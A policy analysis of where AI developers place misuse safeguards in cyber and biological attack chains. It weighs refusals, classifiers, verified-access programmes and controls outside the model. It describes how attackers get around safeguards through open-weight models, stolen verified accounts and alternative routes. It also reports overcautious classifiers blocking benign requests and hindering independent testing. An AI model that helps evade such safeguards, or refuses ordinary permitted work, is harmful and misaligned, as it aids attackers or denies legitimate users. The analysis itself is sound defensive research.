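A threshold tells a developer when to add safeguards, but not at which stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to work out which steps hinder attackers most and to concentrate on withholding help there. That is a good start, but a safeguard at a stage reduces harm much only if four conditions hold:

1. The stage limits the attackers whom the safeguard is meant to stop.
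2. AI makes the stage easier for them.
3. Legitimate users lose little when the model refuses.
4. The attackers have no ready substitute.

The earlier example with three invented attackers illustrates the first two conditions. A safeguard that removed the AI's help with moving inside the network would prevent 92% of the novice's successful attacks, 17% of the mid-tier criminal's and none of the state actor's.

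Suppose attackers can switch to a weaker model that gives them a 0.3 chance of getting through the movement stage. The novice's overall chance of success then falls only from 0.12 to 0.06, so the safeguard prevents half of the novice's successful attacks instead of nearly all. The criminal has no use for the weaker model, because the gang's own people get through that stage half the time.

The third condition is hard to meet because attackers are rare among users. Suppose that one security request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that a filter blocks 95% of those requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 from attackers and almost 20,000 from other users. About 95% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter classifies 98% of all requests correctly.

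### Cyberattacks

Teaching beginners meets the first condition, since AI seems to help novices most with getting started. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers. But students and new security staff ask the same questions, and a novice who can't get an explanation from a model can find a course or a video. Novices also have less need to learn, because they can tell an agent to attack without knowing how to do it themselves. Developers would do better to withhold help with real attacks than teaching.

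Malware writing is a poor target for a different reason. Most novices and gangs can already download or rent the malware they need, and states have programmers, so refusals do little to limit any tier beyond raising the cost of software written for a single purpose. Refusals also do little to hinder honest users, because defenders mostly need to take malware apart, and few need new ransomware. Two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users were used to seek help with malware, so monitoring these requests is at least a good way to notice attackers before they reach a victim.

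Work inside a network is the best target for safeguards against novices. Before AI, this stage was probably what stopped them from carrying out intrusions, and agents can now do it. A safeguard would mostly make gangs do the labour that an agent saves them. The main drawback is that it would also hinder penetration testers, whose job is to do what an intruder would do. Open-weight models are a partial substitute for safeguarded ones, since Kimi K3 has taken over AISI's simulated company network, though far less often than the best American models.

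Safeguards should treat finding a software flaw and exploiting it differently, because the two have different legitimate uses. Defenders need to find flaws in order to repair them, but fewer need a working exploit. The gap between models was also wider for exploit writing. Kimi K3 solved none of the exploit-writing tasks in its official assessment, while the leading models solved about half. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra has since solved all the tasks in that test. Withholding help with exploit writing may therefore deny attackers more than withholding help inside a network, at least until open-weight models catch up. It would most affect capable gangs and states with few experts, but it would have done little to stop the attacker who got into 600 firewalls through weak passwords.

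### Biological attacks

AI clearly helps people write biological plans, but better plans have not yet been shown to get more novices through the laboratory work. Planning help therefore doesn't address a complete beginner's main limit. A group with some trained members may benefit more. Aum Shinrikyo's head of biology, for example, lacked experience in a neighbouring field, and recent tests suggest that AI can help scientists with that problem. Such a group also has few alternatives to AI, because it can't hire a specialist without revealing something about its purpose. Safeguards on detailed planning therefore make more sense against trained groups than against novices, though they also hinder scientists who do the same kind of work legally.

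Laboratory work limits novices, but the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on whether people finished the work. If that is still true of newer models, blocking AI help with laboratory work prevents little. It would also inconvenience many students and researchers.

Developers block some of it anyway, and the possible scale of harm is a reasonable argument for doing so. In Righetti's model, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic started by an individual or small group by 0.9 percentage points. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that increase would prevent about one epidemic every 1,100 years. If such an epidemic killed a million people (an invented figure), the safeguard would save an average of 900 lives a year. The same reasoning wouldn't support a safeguard that prevents one ransomware attack in a thousand and inconveniences everyone who writes software.

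OpenAI has applied this caution to its thresholds by treating models as having crossed one when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much a safeguard at each stage would hold back each tier. In the biological rows, the middle tier is a well-funded group with a few trained members.

| Stage | Novice | Middle tier | State | Loss to legitimate users | Main substitutes |
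|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner guidance | Some | None | None | High | Courses, videos, ready-made tools |
| Malware writing | Little | Little | None | Low | Rented or copied malware |
| Work inside a network | Large | Moderate | Little | High, unless testers have verified access | Open-weight models |
| Finding flaws | Little | Some | Some | Very high | Other models; a state's own researchers |
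| Writing exploits | Some | Moderate | Some | Moderate | Known exploits; a state's own researchers |
| Biological planning | Little | Moderate | Little | Moderate | Published research |
| Laboratory help | Uncertain | Possibly moderate | Little | High | Videos, experienced colleagues |

### What developers block

Anthropic has published the most detailed list, which sorts requests to Claude Fable 5, a general-release model from 2026, into four categories. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the requests for dangerous cyber activity.

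| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage, avoiding detection, moving stolen data out | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit writing, privilege escalation, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Research from public sources, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
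| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing malware, education | Allow |

Anthropic's approach is close to what follows from the four conditions. It compares what each kind of help offers attackers and defenders, which mostly applies the third condition. For flaws, it also applies the fourth by trying to block the discovery of those that other widely available models can't find. It considers it beneficial for Fable to find and repair the rest.

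These cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and social engineering without malware, though Anthropic uses other classifiers for some of the activities they leave out. Yet the NCSC gave its highest rating for AI help to social engineering by the least skilled attackers, and in the models by Murray and colleagues, harm rose most for phishing that redirects invoice payments. The third condition partly explains this gap. An email asking for payment looks much the same whether a criminal or an accounts department sends it, so a strict filter would catch a lot of ordinary office work.

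Guru and colleagues describe similar safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models. These safeguards block requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft, as they arrive. For activities that both attackers and defenders carry out, security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to keep using its models in their work.

Fable may pass a flagged request to an older Opus model, which has its own safeguards, instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic, the conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. This inconveniences honest users less than a refusal, since the weaker model can still answer most questions, while attackers lose the newer model's extra ability. The switch works best against attacks that need that ability, such as a long attack on a network, and makes little difference to requests the older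 model can handle just as well.

OpenAI relies more on vetting users. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in early 2026, its models refuse fewer requests from verified defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to these defenders, while Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists activities that stayed blocked even for verified defenders, including stealing passwords, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

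In August, OpenAI expanded a second programme, Daybreak, to two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around its general models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploits or escalating privileges:

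| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. A penetration tester with Blue access therefore gets little more help with this kind of work than the public does. But OpenAI chose unusually risky requests, and Blue may help much more with the analysis and repair that most defenders spend their time on.

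Red completes 95% of such requests, so the model itself does almost nothing to stop an attacker who gets approval. Much therefore now depends on which customers OpenAI chooses. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, asks for legal statements that the work is authorised, and since September has required individual members to use a physical security key.

### What defenders lose

Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Matt Suiche, a security specialist at the start-up Tolmo, complained that asking Fable to write secure code was enough to get a weaker model, because any cybersecurity term seemed to set off the safeguards. The Context (2026) reports his complaint and that of another researcher, who had the same trouble when asking for a code review. Anthropic lists secure coding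 as a benign use, so these are mistakes by its own standard.

The biology safeguards have made similar errors. The software developer Osmani lists harmless questions that Fable passed to the weaker model, including "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, and a question about a favourite fish.

These anecdotes come from people who chose to complain publicly, so they don't show how often such errors happen. But the developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. OpenAI expected Astra to cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately intends.

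Safeguards can also hinder independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 before Anthropic temporarily withdrew it, because the model refused some test questions or passed them to Opus. Outsiders who can't test the strongest version have to rely on the developer's account of what the safeguards block.

In RAND's human trial, half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, which is the closest figure to a refusal rate. Aguirre and colleagues concluded that the refusals made participants less efficient.

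Each of those refusals was both a success for the safeguards, because the participants were imitating attackers, and a false alarm, because they were authorised people practising on a test system, like students on a security course. The model could not distinguish an attacker from an authorised user.

The trial can't show how much harm refusals prevent, because everyone with AI had models with safeguards. Measuring this would require a third group using the same models without safeguards. If that group finished many more attack chains, the safeguards would be doing more than slowing people down.

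### Whether attackers can go elsewhere

The most common objection is that attackers can use open-weight models, which no developer can monitor or withdraw. The NCSC has already found attackers using cheap ones. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every 4.7 months, the faster of AISI's two estimates, the best open-weight models can manage tasks only about 35% to 55% as long as the best closed models can.

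A safeguard on a closed model therefore delays attackers only by months. Each new generation of models renews this delay, as long as the gap stays open and developers keep protecting their newest models. Four months can help a company a lot, but only if it uses them to repair the flaws a new model has found.

Weaker safeguards elsewhere also affect how developers judge their own. Under Google's framework, if another public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk. This is correct for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least protected model becomes the standard for all of them. Anthropic has a related worry. In its policy, it no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors do, and it separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

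Verified access gives criminals a second route, because they can buy or steal the accounts of people who have it. Prices for stolen AI accounts and credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to the National CIO Review. This suggests that the safeguards have some effect, since buyers would have little reason to pay more if a free model were just as good, but rising demand for AI in general could also explain the increase. Either way, a stolen account costs money and may stop working at any time, which will put off some beginners, though an organised gang may treat it as a business expense.

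Attackers can also respond to a safeguard by changing their method. In an earlier example, blocking phishing only halved an attacker's chance of getting in, because the attacker could still exploit software flaws. Safeguards hold up better at a stage that most routes pass through. A ransomware gang can get in through phishing, a bought login or a software flaw, but it then has to get from the first machine to the important ones. This is another reason for safeguards to target attackers' work inside the network rather than any single way in.

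The last objection is that a developer can't see an attacker's skill. A novice and an expert may send the same request, and Guru and colleagues found only a weak relation between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk scores. So neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably refuse one group while helping the other, even though both define biological thresholds by the attacker's background.

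Developers can use a skill tier in a threshold to decide when a model has become dangerous, then base the safeguards on something other than the user's skill. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, and a developer can check some of that without judging skill. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high risk. This should spare most users the extra refusals, though it can't do much about a person with a new account and no history. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes using signs that an account is trustworthy to reduce wrongful blocks.

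### Controls outside the model

Some safeguards work whichever model the attacker uses, because they act on parts of an attack that the model doesn't control. Anthropic (2026) has called for governments and industry to invest in this kind of resilience against both cyber and biological attacks.

Patching known flaws and requiring two-factor authentication would have stopped much of what AI-assisted attackers achieved in 2026, including the break-ins through 600 firewalls. These measures meet the fourth condition better than any refusal, because removing a weakness protects the victim equally well against open-weight and closed models. Detection has a similar advantage, and it matters most once attackers are inside a network, where a small risk of discovery at each step adds up over a long attack.

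Thousands of separate organisations have to act, and small companies have the least time and money to do so. AI can help them by finding flaws sooner. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain higher permissions. But somebody still has to write and install the repairs. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published repair, so faster discovery can leave organisations that are slow to install repairs worse off.

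Payment controls act on the final stage of a crime for money. They include tracing cryptocurrency, closing services that launder it, and discouraging victims from paying. Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of ransomware victims pay. If that fell to 15%, a gang whose successful attacks doubled because of AI would earn no more than before. Its victims would still have to recover their systems, which accounts for most of the cost in the model. Payment controls therefore reduce harm mainly if they persuade gangs to give up or attack less. They have no effect on spies, or on people who only want to destroy things.

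In biology, the closest equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The manufacturer compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for buying. Screening targets the acquisition stage, which an AI model can advise on but can't carry out. It burdens legitimate users little, because most orders have nothing to do with dangerous organisms and researchers who need such sequences can explain why. Screening is most useful against novices and small groups that depend on commercial suppliers. A state programme can make its own DNA, and an insider like the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters already works with the organism.

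At the end of 2025, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union legally required every supplier to screen, so the protection from screening depended on which companies chose to do it. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework directed researchers with government funding to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.
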